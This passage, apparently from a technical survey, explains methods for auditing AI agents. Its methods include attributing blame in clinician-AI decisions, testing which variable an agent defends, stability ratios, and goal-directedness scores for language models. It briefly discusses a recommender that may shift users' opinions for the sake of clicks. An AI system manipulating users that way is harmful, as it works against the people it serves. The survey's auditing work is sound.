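The reverse state-specific effect measures how much the outcome would change if somebody undid the change in treatment but kept the later actions that followed from it. Here, undoing it would lower the chance of success from 0.82 to 0.374, so the effect is −0.446 and the equation becomes 0.82 = 0.374 + 0.446. The equation holds because the hybrid result appears in both terms and cancels.

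Another way to measure the environment's part, which might seem more natural, is to change the treatment and make everyone repeat their recorded actions. This measures the state-specific effect. In the heating example it is also +1 degree because the effects add up, but in general the two measures can differ because the benefit of one treatment can depend on the treatments that follow.

### Dividing the effect further

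Shapley values divide the agents' part of the effect among them. The analyst computes these values by letting each group of agents respond to the change while everyone else repeats their recorded actions. In the sepsis run, the AI's later recommendations account for about 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's own later choices for about 19%.

The researchers suggest using this decomposition to assign blame. A clinician may be able to foresee how a treatment affects the patient but not how a new AI system will respond to it. Excluding the AI's part would leave the clinician with 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10. Percentages work when all the parts have the same sign. In the caretaker example, the parts are −1 and +1, so the total is 0 and percentages would be meaningless.

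The researchers divide the environment's part among the patient's later states in proportion to each state's intrinsic contribution to the uncertainty about the effect. Almost all of it went to the patient's state at step 13. This result identifies the moment an investigator most needs to reconstruct, but it doesn't measure that moment's share of the harm. The method would give no breakdown if nothing in the environment or the agents' choices were random, because there would be no uncertainty to divide.

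In a larger test, the researchers collected 8,728 alternative actions, each with a total effect of at least 0.8, from 600 failed runs. The sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects could differ from their joint effect by as much as 95%, while the Shapley values always added up to it. The effect that passed through the clinician shrank as the clinician's trust in the AI grew, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode a recommendation.

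An earlier sepsis experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues shows why an investigator should care how an action's effect reached the outcome. Even when the clinician's trust in the AI was fairly high (0.6, where 1 is complete trust), close to 40% of the AI actions with large total effects also had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician. A different recommendation might have saved the patient by making the clinician step in, without being a better treatment.

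The other test used a gridworld, a simulated world of square cells. A language model, the planner, assigned two actors objects to collect and places to deliver them. Some cells had random penalties, which were smaller for an actor carrying an object of the matching color. In the recorded run, both actors delivered pink objects, and the total reward was 183.2.

Two replays of this run each changed one decision. In the first, the second actor was forced to ignore its instruction and pick up a green object. In the second, the planner's instruction was changed from pink to green. Both changes had the same total effect on average, but they produced it differently. The actor's choice worked partly through the penalties and partly through later actions. Because the planner can't move objects itself, its instruction worked entirely through the agents, specifically the second actor, and its state-specific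 and reverse state-specific effects were both zero.

When the actor picked up the green object on its own, the planner responded by sending the actor to the green delivery point. The split among agents still gave the actor 100% of the effect and the planner none, because the method sets the actor's movements directly, without the instruction that originally produced them. An auditor of a team of AI agents could therefore overlook an orchestrator that acts only by giving orders. Changing the orchestrator's own decisions, as in the second replay, avoids this mistake.

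### When two models give different answers

Every replay depends on a model of how noise and actions produce outcomes, and data may not determine that model. The figure of 1/3 for Glenn's cold is correct only if insecticide never protects anyone. Suppose instead that it protects the 20% who would otherwise have caught a cold and gives colds to a different 30%. The rates with and without spraying are still 30% and 20%, but now the spraying caused every cold that followed it, and Joe owes Glenn $300. Even a perfect randomized trial couldn't distinguish the two models, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the spraying.

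The same problem arises with the heat exchanger when nobody records the weather, because its log is then also consistent with a building where the setting has no effect. Reversing the setting in a particular hour would have changed the temperature by two degrees in the heat exchanger's building but not at all in the other. Choosing the settings at random wouldn't show which building the log came from.

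*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition* gets a single answer by assuming that the noise terms are independent of each other, which rules out hidden common causes, and that they satisfy noise monotonicity. If a patient's possible next states are ranked from worst to best, noise monotonicity means that a higher noise value (more luck) never leads to a worse state, whatever the patient's present condition and treatment. In Joe's case, this assumption rules out the model in which the spray protects some people and harms others.

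Recorded runs can't confirm this assumption, because a model that satisfies it can reproduce the probabilities of any such decision process. The analyst also has to choose the ranking. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested wrong rankings in a simulation with a known true model, in which six agents move through a network. Some produced large errors, although exactly reversing the right ranking caused little error.

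The researchers didn't know the true model for the sepsis simulator, so they tried five other rankings, and the overall patterns stayed much the same. The later study repeated this check with similar results. But both checks covered averages over many actions, where errors in individual cases can cancel out, so they only weakly support a figure such as the 73.5% assigned to one clinician for one decision.

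An investigator who can't justify a ranking can report the range of answers that fit the data. For Joe, that range is $100 to $300. For the hour in which the heating agent did nothing, only one answer fits if Y = D + A is correct, because the weather term can be calculated from the action and the temperature.

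## Disturbing a variable to see whether the agent defends it

An agent that steers a variable will tend to undo other people's attempts to move it, so an auditor can look for steering by trying to move the variable. William Powers turned this idea into a test for people and animals. The test is part of perceptual control theory, which explains behavior as a way of keeping perceptions at preferred values.

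### The test for the controlled variable

Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, gives nine steps. The version below condenses them and adds a comparison of rival guesses:

1. Guess which variable the agent controls.
2. Predict how far a disturbance would move that variable if the agent did nothing.
3. Disturb the variable in different directions and by different amounts, and measure how far it moves.
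4. If it moves about as far as predicted, reject the guess. If it moves much less, find out what is opposing the disturbance.
5. Check that the agent can affect the variable and can sense it, then block the sensing. If the guess is right, the opposition will stop.
6. Try other variables that the agent might be controlling instead.

Powers imagines pushing a life-sized statue that hardly tilts. An iron rod hidden behind it might be holding it up, in which case nothing is controlling the statue. Or motors might be tilting the base just enough to counter every push. In this second case, the experimenter covers a nearby photocell and the statue still resists, so the photocell must serve some other purpose. When the experimenter disconnects four strain gauges in the base, the statue tilts. The system was sensing where the weight pressed on the base, not the angle an onlooker would notice.

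The test also works when nobody can inspect the agent's internal workings. Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, suggests that a beaver building a dam may be controlling the noise of running water. To test this, an experimenter could play that noise through a loudspeaker. If the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the noise stops, the guess has not been ruled out, and the experimenter tries other disturbances.

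The compensating agent in the building passes the first four steps if the weather is the only disturbance, but it fails the fifth. It senses the weather but doesn't read the thermometer, so covering the thermometer changes nothing. It also wouldn't react if a tenant's fan heater warmed the building by a degree. Strictly, it cancels one cause of temperature changes and doesn't defend the temperature itself. An auditor should try several kinds of disturbance, including some that the agent could detect only through their effect on the target variable.

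### The stability ratio

The stability ratio turns the comparison in the fourth step into a number:

stability ratio = variance of Y with the agent idle / variance of Y with the agent acting.

Marken (2014), in *Nature of Control*, defines the measure as expected variation divided by observed variation. A ratio of 1 means the agent doesn't change how much the variable varies. A ratio above 1 means the agent steadies the variable, and a ratio below 1 means the agent makes it vary more.

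| Agent | Variance of Y | Stability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1 | 1 |
| Random | 2 | 0.5 |
| Faulty (heats in warm hours, cools in cold ones) | 4 | 0.25 |
| Compensating, idle in one hour out of ten | 0.1 | 10 |
| Compensating for 90% of each push | 0.01 | 100 |
| Compensating | 0 | no limit |

Transfer entropy, information flow, causal strength and empowerment are all at least as high for the random agent as for the compensating agent. The stability ratio separates the two clearly, and the analyst doesn't need to know that the compensating agent is aiming for 20 degrees, because an agent that held the building at 17 would get the same ratio. Marken illustrates this with a task in which people use a mouse to keep a cursor under a target. If someone deliberately keeps the cursor an inch to the right, the average distance from the target is large, which suggests poor control, but the stability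 ratio is still high.

The ratio depends on what disturbs the variable. Suppose the fan heater comes on at random in half of the hours and adds one degree. This raises the variance by 0.25, to 1.25 with the agent idle and 0.25 with the compensating agent, so the ratio drops from infinity to 5. That value combines a disturbance the agent cancels completely with one it ignores. Separate ratios, infinite for the weather and 1 for the fan heater, are more informative.

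*Living Control Systems*, a paper on honey bees, states that researchers can identify a controlled variable only by disturbing it. A disturbance is necessary, but the researchers needn't cause it themselves. The weather disturbs the building every hour, and if the agent is sometimes offline for unrelated reasons, the log contains the variable's variance both with and without the agent. A deliberate disturbance has the advantage that the auditor knows its size and timing and can be sure that nothing else caused it.

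### What people miss when they watch

In Marken's tracking task, a computer keeps pushing the cursor sideways by a changing amount that the person can't see. Once someone is good at the task, the correlation between cursor and mouse is usually between −0.2 and 0.2. The correlation between the mouse and the unseen disturbance is usually stronger than −0.99. Kennaway's simulated controllers showed the same pattern.

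People may be responding to some feature of the cursor's path that the correlation doesn't capture, such as its speed. *Stimulus-Response vs. Control* (Marken, 2014) tests this by running the same disturbance twice in a row. The mouse movements in the two halves correlate at about 0.99, but the cursor movements usually correlate near 0 and rarely above 0.3. If such a feature determined the response by itself, the cursor's two paths should have matched as well. People aren't repeating the movements from memory, because anyone who tries the second half with closed eyes soon loses the target. Marken's explanation is that the cursor and the mouse affect each other at the same time, which hides the effect of either one on the other.

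An auditor can find out which of several variables an agent is defending by comparing the agent's actions with the disturbance to each variable. In an experiment by Powers, one handle moved three cursors, each with its own hidden disturbance, and the subject chose one cursor to hold still. The handle's movements were nearly a mirror image of the disturbance to that cursor. In *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, Marken describes a program that automates the search. A player's mouse moves three characters at once, and the program identifies the one the player is moving on purpose as the character whose movements have the lowest correlation with its own disturbance. An auditor could likewise apply a different small disturbance to each of several variables and look for one that doesn't follow its own disturbance.

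When control is good, the relation between disturbance and action depends on how the equipment acts on the variable, and hardly at all on how the agent works inside. If the boiler lost half its power, a good controller would send commands twice as strong to offset the same cold weather, although the controller had not changed. The size of the response can therefore mislead an observer about the agent, which Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, calls a behavioral illusion.

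Without a disturbance of known size, people are bad at recognizing control. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed viewers a 32-second video of two people holding pens in opposite ends of a knotted rubber band. One person moved a pen about, and the other had been told to keep the knot over a dot. None of the 102 viewers in the first study worked out those instructions. Many thought the person was drawing something, such as two kangaroos boxing. In an online study, 13% of the 203 people new to the video got it right. Telling viewers where to look didn't help. Of those told to watch the knot, 5 out of 40 succeeded, and of those told to watch the pen, 4 out of 39 did.

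In a follow-up study covered by Medical Xpress (2019), people doing a computer task produced writing they hadn't intended while they were controlling something else, and most observers failed to detect what the participants were controlling. An auditor who guesses an agent's aim from its actions could likewise mistake a side effect of control for its purpose.

### From feedback gain to the stability ratio

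Engineers describe a controller by its loop gain, K. Suppose a new heating agent watches the thermometer instead of the weather, and cools by K degrees for every degree of excess. If y is the temperature minus 20, d the disturbance and a the action, then

y = d + a and a = −K y.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives y = d − K y, so

y = d / (1 + K).

The agent shrinks the effect of every lasting disturbance to 1/(1 + K) of its size, so the stability ratio is (1 + K)². With K = 9, a tenth of each disturbance's effect remains, the variance is a hundredth of what it would be with the agent idle, and the stability ratio is 100.

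Powers derived a more general version that also covers nonlinear systems, if they settle after a disturbance. In tracking experiments, the subjects' loop gain was typically at least 30. A gain of 30 leaves about 3% of each disturbance and gives a stability ratio of 961.

If K is negative, the agent heats when the building is already too warm. A gain of −0.5 doubles the effect of the disturbance, which gives a ratio of 0.25, the same as for the faulty agent. A gain of −0.9 multiplies it by ten. At −1 or below, the temperature never settles, and either swings back and forth or diverges.

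An agent with a high gain also has to avoid overreacting. Powers shows that a controller that acts in steps should move only part of the way towards its calculated response each time. With K = 9, the best fraction is a tenth, and at a fifth or more the corrections never settle. Because the agent responds gradually, the formula gives the error that remains once it has had time to respond.

The speed of the disturbance therefore matters. Suppose an agent reads the temperature at the end of each hour, works out what the weather did, and cancels that push in the next hour. If the weather changes at random every hour, the correction always comes too late. The temperature is then off by the difference between this hour's push and the last one. That difference has a variance of 2, so the stability ratio is 0.5, as low as for the random agent. If the weather is instead drawn at random once a day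 and stays the same for 24 hours, the temperature can be off only in the first hour of each day, so the average variance is 2/24 and the ratio is 12.

The strength of the disturbance also matters. If the weather pushed the temperature by three degrees and the compensating agent could still offset only one, the temperature would be two degrees off every hour. The ratio would be 9/4, or 2.25, even though the agent was doing everything it could. An auditor should use disturbances that the agent has the time and capacity to correct, and report their speed and size.

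Bostock (2023), in *Differential Optimization Reframes and Generalizes Utility-Maximization*, works with a closely related ratio. The idea is to freeze the agent, so that its actions no longer respond to anything, and compare how strongly an earlier variable affects a later one in the two cases. Using logarithms to base 2,

differential optimization = log₂ (effect with the agent frozen / effect with the agent responding).

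For the agent with feedback gain K, differential optimization is log₂(1 + K), which is half the logarithm of the stability ratio and equals 3.3 when K = 9. The two measures differ for the random agent, which scores 0 on differential optimization, the same as the idle agent, because its coin flips make the temperature more variable but don't change how the temperature responds to the weather. The stability ratio better shows whether the building is steadier, while differential optimization better shows whether the agent opposes a particular disturbance.

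A negative value means that the agent amplifies an influence. If the manager changes the setting from 20 degrees to 16, the temperature stays the same while the agent is frozen but falls by four degrees when the agent can respond. Bostock proposes characterizing an agent by the influences it removes and those it amplifies. A commenter objects that a list of things an agent responds to doesn't reveal what it wants, since both teams in a soccer match respond to the ball. A reply to this is that the players remove the influence of the ball's starting position by forcing it towards the goal. The position of the opponents' goal has a large influence on where the ball ends up. An auditor therefore has reason to change settings and instructions as well as disturb the target variable.

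### How much the agent has to know

Steadying a variable usually requires information about what is disturbing it. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem puts a limit on how much an agent can achieve with a given amount. Let X be the state before the agent acts and Y the state afterwards. Then

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A),

where B is the most entropy that any blind policy, meaning one that ignores X, could remove from any starting distribution.

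The proof starts with the occasions on which the agent takes one particular action. The action doesn't vary among these, so the agent does no better than a blind one and removes at most B bits. Averaging over all actions gives H(X | A) − H(Y | A) ≤ B. The theorem follows because H(X | A) = H(X) − I(X; A) and H(Y) ≥ H(Y | A). B has to bound the reduction for every starting distribution because the states that lead an agent to one action can be distributed quite differently from the states as a whole.

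A guessing game shows how the limit works. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-bit strings, all equally likely, and the player enters a string. The output is 00000 if the two match and the secret string otherwise. The player tries to make the entropy of the output as low as possible.

A player who knows nothing can always enter 11111. The output is then 00000 for two of the 32 secret strings, which lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 4.938. A player who sees the first bit can copy it and enter ones for the rest, and so match two of the secret strings instead of one.

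| Bits seen | Secret strings that give 00000 | Entropy left | Entropy removed | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.938 | 0.062 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.851 | 0.149 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.637 | 0.363 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

B is 1 bit here. If the secret string were equally likely to be 00000 or 11111, always entering 11111 would make the output certain and remove the whole bit of uncertainty. With all 32 strings equally likely, the player stays well below the limit, because a bit or two of information helps little in a game that requires an exact match. Even a player who sees the whole string, and so has 5 bits of information, removes no entropy by always entering its exact opposite.

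In the heating example, by contrast, B is 0 and the compensating agent meets the limit exactly.

An auditor can also use the theorem to work out how much information a controller must be getting. If the temperature's entropy is 1 bit lower than it would be without the agent, and no blind policy could have lowered it, then whatever is keeping the temperature steady must be getting at least 1 bit of information about the weather per hour. If the agent's inputs can't supply that much, the auditor should look for another controller.

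### When the test gives the wrong answer

Some variables resist disturbance without anything controlling them. Ear plugs reduce noise without any information about it, while noise-cancelling headphones have to measure the sound to produce its opposite. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Marken recalls William James's comparison of iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both seem to be heading for a goal, but a card in the way stops the filings, whereas Romeo finds a way over the wall.

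An auditor who calculates the expected change from theory will mistake passive resistance for control if they overlook something like the statue's iron rod. Measuring the change with the agent disconnected avoids this error, because the rod is there whether or not the agent is connected. In the building with very thick walls, this method gives a variance of 0 both with and without the agent, so the ratio is undefined. *Behavioral Control*, a demonstration with a sheepdog and a stray sheep, therefore treats the ratio as a measure of control only for variables that something is disturbing.

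If a backup thermostat takes over when the auditor disconnects the agent, it can keep the temperature steady and lead the auditor to underestimate the agent's control. The auditor therefore has to switch off the backup as well.

Two variables that move together are harder to tell apart. Suppose someone has to keep a rectangle at a constant size by adjusting its width while a computer changes its height between 8 and 12 centimeters. If the person keeps the area at exactly 100 square centimeters, the perimeter barely changes, going from 41 to 40.7 centimeters. If the width had stayed at 10 centimeters, the perimeter would have gone from 36 to 44. The perimeter's stability ratio is therefore 576, although the person isn't controlling the perimeter.

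A high ratio is therefore not enough to identify the controlled variable, and the auditor has to compare it with the ratios of other candidates. More varied disturbances make the candidates easier to tell apart. If the height takes the values 5, 10 and 20 equally often, the perimeter's ratio falls to 7, while the area's ratio still has no limit.

The variable an agent controls may not be the one named in its instructions. In *Just Following Instructions* (2017), Marken asks people to keep a disk on a screen at a constant size, and they do this well as long as the six disks around it stay the same. In an example run, when the surrounding disks began to grow and shrink, the central disk grew and shrank with them, and control of its size became almost three times less accurate. The person had been controlling the disk's size relative to its surroundings, which a test with fixed surroundings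 could not have distinguished from controlling its actual size.

The test fails for a different reason when an agent pushes a quantity as high as it can. An agent that always heats by one degree gets a stability ratio of 1, the same as the idle agent, although it raises the average temperature. A recommender that maximizes viewing time may behave similarly. If the system is already doing all it can and an auditor cuts viewing by ten minutes a day, it cannot recover those minutes, so viewing time will seem undefended.

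*The ground of optimization* has the same difficulty, since it defines optimization by a set of target states. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no such set, because they would want to go faster at any speed. Comparing the quantity's average with the agent on and off will show that such an agent has an effect, but not that it acts in order to produce it. To test whether it does, the auditor has to change which actions raise the quantity and see whether the agent switches to them.

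## Testing whether the agent acts for the sake of the variable

An agent that always heats raises the average temperature and also dries the air, but it may be heating for the sake of only one of these effects, or neither. To find out, an auditor can ask what the agent would do if heating stopped having a particular effect. If the agent would heat just as much when a humidifier kept the air equally moist regardless of its actions, the dryness is a side effect. If it would stop heating because heating no longer warmed the building, the warmth is an aim, or at least a means to one.

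*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this test to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water as well as a valve does, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

### Intervening on mechanisms

An ordinary intervention sets a variable to a value. Kenton and colleagues also intervene on a variable's mechanism, the rule that determines its value from its direct causes. They add a node for every variable's mechanism to the causal graph. In the building, the temperature's mechanism is Y = D + A, and the action's mechanism is the agent's policy. An arrow from the temperature's mechanism to the policy means that the policy would change if the equipment worked differently.

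The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left 30%, so the mouse chooses right.

If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, a mouse that has learned this will choose left. It will also choose left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice makes the mouse slip to the other side 75% of the time. The mouse's policy responds both to where the cheese is and to how its choice affects its position. To find out whether the mouse cares about the cheese or its position, the experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese the same in every square. The mouse then stops adapting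 to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese.

The general algorithm works like this:

1. Take each pair of nodes, including the mechanisms. Hold all the other nodes fixed, change one of the pair, and draw an arrow to the other if it responds.
2. For each arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V, stop W from affecting anything else. If V's mechanism no longer responds, W was only a means.
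3. Restore W's effects and stop V from affecting anything. If V's mechanism still responds, it wasn't adapting for the sake of V's effects.
4. If an arrow passes both tests, label V a decision and W a goal. Decisions and goals connected by such arrows belong to the same agent.

The mouse still adapts to the cheese's location when nothing further depends on the cheese, but it stops adapting when its choice no longer affects its position. The algorithm therefore labels the choice a decision and the cheese a goal.

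Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the right decisions and goals under strong assumptions, including that the agents know about every change and respond optimally, and that the experimenter can rewrite any mechanism. Nobody can meet all these conditions in a deployed system, but an auditor who suspects that the agent acts for the sake of one particular variable needs only a few of the experiments. In the building, the auditor could swap the heating and cooling connections, so that Y = D − A. An agent acting for the sake of the temperature would learn to send the opposite commands and bring the temperature back to 20 degrees.

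### When the policy is frozen

The compensating agent would fail this test. Its rule is A = −D whatever the equipment does, so after the swap the building would be two degrees off every hour. A thermostat would fail too, although it resists ordinary disturbances well. If its heater began to cool the room, it would keep the heater on as the room got colder.

Kenton and colleagues reply that designers who knew about the reversed heater would have built a different thermostat. They therefore say that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent, but that the thermostat alone is not one. Likewise, they count the process that trains a reinforcement-learning system as an agent, but generally not the trained policy, because a frozen policy no longer adapts.

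An auditor may therefore have to retrain a frozen policy to test it. Suppose a recommender shifts its users' opinions, and the auditor wants to know whether it does so for the sake of clicks. Engineers could retrain it on simulated users who click as before but whose opinions never change. If the new policy made the same recommendations, the shift in opinions was probably a side effect. The reliability of this result would depend on how accurately the simulation reproduced real users' clicks.

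*Agent Incentives* proposed removing a recommender's motive to change users' opinions by rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this may not work if engineers build the model from past clicks. Those clicks partly reflect how users changed in response to recommendations, so the trained policy can still depend on how opinions shift. A causal graph with mechanisms shows where the model came from, which an ordinary causal graph leaves out.

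An auditor who tests a system's parts separately can also miss an aim of the whole system. In actor-critic learning, one component (the critic) predicts the reward for each action, and another (the actor) uses those predictions to choose actions. If an experimenter holds the critic fixed and changes how actions affect the world, the actor doesn't adapt, because it relies only on the critic's predictions. The two together do adapt, so the auditor should test the whole system as well as its parts.

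A language model running the building might adapt without retraining if the auditor mentioned the swapped connections in its instructions or let it watch a few hours of readings. If it then reversed its commands, it would pass the test. If it didn't, it might not be acting for the sake of the temperature, or it might not have learned what its commands now do. Asking it to predict the temperature after each command would help to distinguish these explanations.

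### Predicting the policy from a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that this approach doesn't specify which variables count as mechanisms. The same mouse can be modeled with or without mechanism nodes, and the algorithm finds an agent only if the model includes them. The algorithm also gives only a yes-or-no answer. They instead propose a score based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system if doing so helps predict its behavior.

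Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares two predictions of the agent's actions. One assumes that the agent pursues a certain utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. The other assumes that the agent picks at random. For a single decision among n actions, the score is

MEG_U = max_β E[ log₂ π_β(A | D) − log₂(1/n) ],

where E is the average over what the agent observes and does. The prediction π_β gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action). The number β describes how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 its choices are random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action. Among all policies that reach a given average utility, this form is the most random one, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and competence.

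Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%, and the score is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, and so would one that always avoided it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score instead.

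If the utility function is known, the algorithm for finding β has three steps:

1. Start with any β and calculate the predicted policy.
2. Run both policies in the environment and compare their average utilities. If the agent does better than predicted, raise β. If it does worse, lower β.
3. Repeat until the averages match, then calculate the score.

If the utility function is unknown, the score is the highest that any utility function over the chosen variable can give. The algorithm represents the utility function as a neural network and adjusts it along with β. It may not find the best function, so its result is only a lower bound on the score. Whether or not the utility function is known, the analyst has to be able to run other policies in the environment, so a log alone is not enough.

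MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent scores 0 for a utility it can't affect, and that multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change the score. They also prove that, when the utility functions are unknown, an agent scores at least as high for a variable S as for a later variable T if S carries all the information that connects the agent's actions with T. For example, if tenants' comfort depends only on the temperature, the agent must score at least as high for temperature as for comfort, so the auditor doesn't need to measure comfort. But if comfort also depends on the weather, this guarantee no longer holds, because the agent may want different temperatures on different days.

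One test of the measure used CliffWorld, a grid in which an agent must reach a goal square while wind pushes it towards a cliff. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%, the score with an unknown utility fell from 26.1 to 0.09. A second experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four. The best policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. With an unknown utility, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal explained this better.

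The score for the true reward is sensitive to mistakes. A policy that moved at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4, presumably because some of those moves risked going over the cliff. A low score might therefore come from an agent that pursues the reward but makes mistakes.

### Why the idle agent scores as high as the compensating one

When the utility over the temperature is unknown, the compensating agent scores log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, the maximum for three actions. A preference for 20 degrees predicts all its actions. But the idle agent also scores 1.58 bits, because a preference for being exactly one degree off predicts that it will always do nothing. The random agent scores 0.58 bits, because a dislike of being one degree off correctly rules out doing nothing but can't predict whether the agent will heat or cool.

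Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score in this building. Twenty degrees is the only temperature the agent can reach in both kinds of weather, so some utility function always fits the policy. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the same problem arises when the chosen variable is the agent's own actions. Any deterministic policy then looks perfectly goal-directed, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be pointless.

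One way to improve the test is to add situations in which a made-up goal would predict the wrong action. Suppose a third of the hours are calm, with D = 0. The idle agent then leaves the building at 20 degrees in some hours when it could have moved it to 19 or 21, and at 19 or 21 in others when it could have moved it to 20. No single preference explains both, so its score falls to 0.43 bits. The other way is to specify the utility in advance, for example as −Y², which is highest at 20 degrees.

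| Agent | Any utility | Any utility, with calm hours | Utility −Y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensating | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Idle | 1.58 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Random | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Faulty (heats in warm hours, cools in cold ones) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The faulty agent gets the maximum score for −Y² because it reliably takes the worst possible action. An auditor should therefore report which utility function fits best and whether the agent raises or lowers it.

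MacDermott and colleagues point out that two nearly identical policies can also score very differently if one different move at the start leads them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that combining the score with the interventions of Kenton and colleagues might separate real goals from ones that fit only under the usual conditions.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that has none. Its goal-directedness score is 0, the same as for a mouse with no interest in cheese. This is a fair objection to using the score to measure what an agent wants, but it matters less for auditing control, since an agent can't steer a variable it can't affect.

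Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece or just to stop being hungry, and the same behavior fits all three. An agent that holds a building at 20 degrees may be aiming for the temperature, the reading on the thermometer or the manager's approval. An auditor can tell any two of these goals apart with an experiment, such as moving the thermometer next to a radiator, but can't test every possible description of the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard add that when several agents respond to one another, the calculations quickly become intractable.

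### How small a target the agent hits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, suggests measuring how unlikely it is that an outcome as good as the one reached would have come about without optimization. The analyst ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst and chooses a baseline distribution over them. Then

optimization power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one reached),

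where P is the probability under the baseline. Reaching the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes takes 2 bits.

In the building, the baseline is an agent that picks each of the three actions equally often, and outcomes closer to 20 degrees rank higher. Deviations of zero, one and two degrees are then equally likely. The compensating agent always gets the best third of outcomes, so it scores log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The idle agent always gets the middle third, so it scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits. The random agent gets the best third half the time and the worst third otherwise, so it averages 0.79 bits.

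The random agent scores higher than the idle one, although it doubles the variance. A ranking doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another, so the random agent gets no extra penalty for being two degrees off. If the manager preferred large deviations, the idle and random agents would keep the same scores, and the compensating agent would score 0.

The baseline matters just as much:

| Agent | Baseline: all three actions equally often | Baseline: random agent | Baseline: idle agent |
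|---|---|---|---|
| Compensating | 1.58 | 1 | no limit |
| Idle | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| Random | 0.79 | 0.5 | no limit |
| Faulty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The idle agent seems as good as the compensating one when both are measured against the random agent, because the random agent never leaves the building exactly one degree off. If the idle agent is the baseline instead, even one hour at 20 degrees counts as infinitely surprising, since the idle agent never produces that temperature.

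Yudkowsky recognizes that someone has to supply the ranking. If 30 coin flips give a random-looking sequence, one could always claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. As a safeguard, he proposes that stating the goal should shorten the description of what happens, and that no simpler explanation should exist. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to say that it wants to. The same safeguard would rule out the claim that the idle agent wants to be one degree off, since "it does nothing" is simpler.

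*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares this measure with two alternatives that use utilities instead of a ranking. One is based on the share of the baseline's expected utility, counted from the worst outcome listed, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Its flaw is that it depends on the worst outcome listed even if that outcome never happens. With the utility −Y² and all three actions equally likely, the compensating agent scores 0.81 bits. Listing an impossible disaster with a utility of −1,000 raises its score to 1.58 bits.

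The other alternative, proposed by John Wentworth, converts utilities into probabilities. The difference in bits between two actions then equals the difference in their expected utilities. But the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits without changing behavior. The essay concludes that a good measure has yet to be found.

A commenter argues that choosing the baseline is the whole problem. Getting a taco takes little effort in Berkeley and a lot in a desert, but a measure can reflect this only if someone has already worked out how likely a taco is in each place. The commenter also imagines two equally easy buttons to press, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first counts as far more optimization. An auditor may care more about the size of the effect than the effort, so the button example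 is a less serious objection than the choice of baseline.

### Tests on language models

For language models, researchers have mostly started from a goal stated in the prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses its abilities to reach such a goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

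In the building, the reward is −Y² and the random result is calculated with all three actions equally likely. The compensating agent then scores 1, the idle agent 0.4, the random agent −0.2 and the faulty agent −1.4. These scores assume that all four agents can compensate perfectly.

For a language model, someone has to measure those abilities. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues gave eight models tasks with simulated blocks, such as building the tallest possible tower from two of them. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong. The researchers separately tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block, then calculated how tall a tower the model would build if it measured that carefully every time.

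Most models fell short of their full abilities, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without doing so. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, but it still did far worse than it could have.

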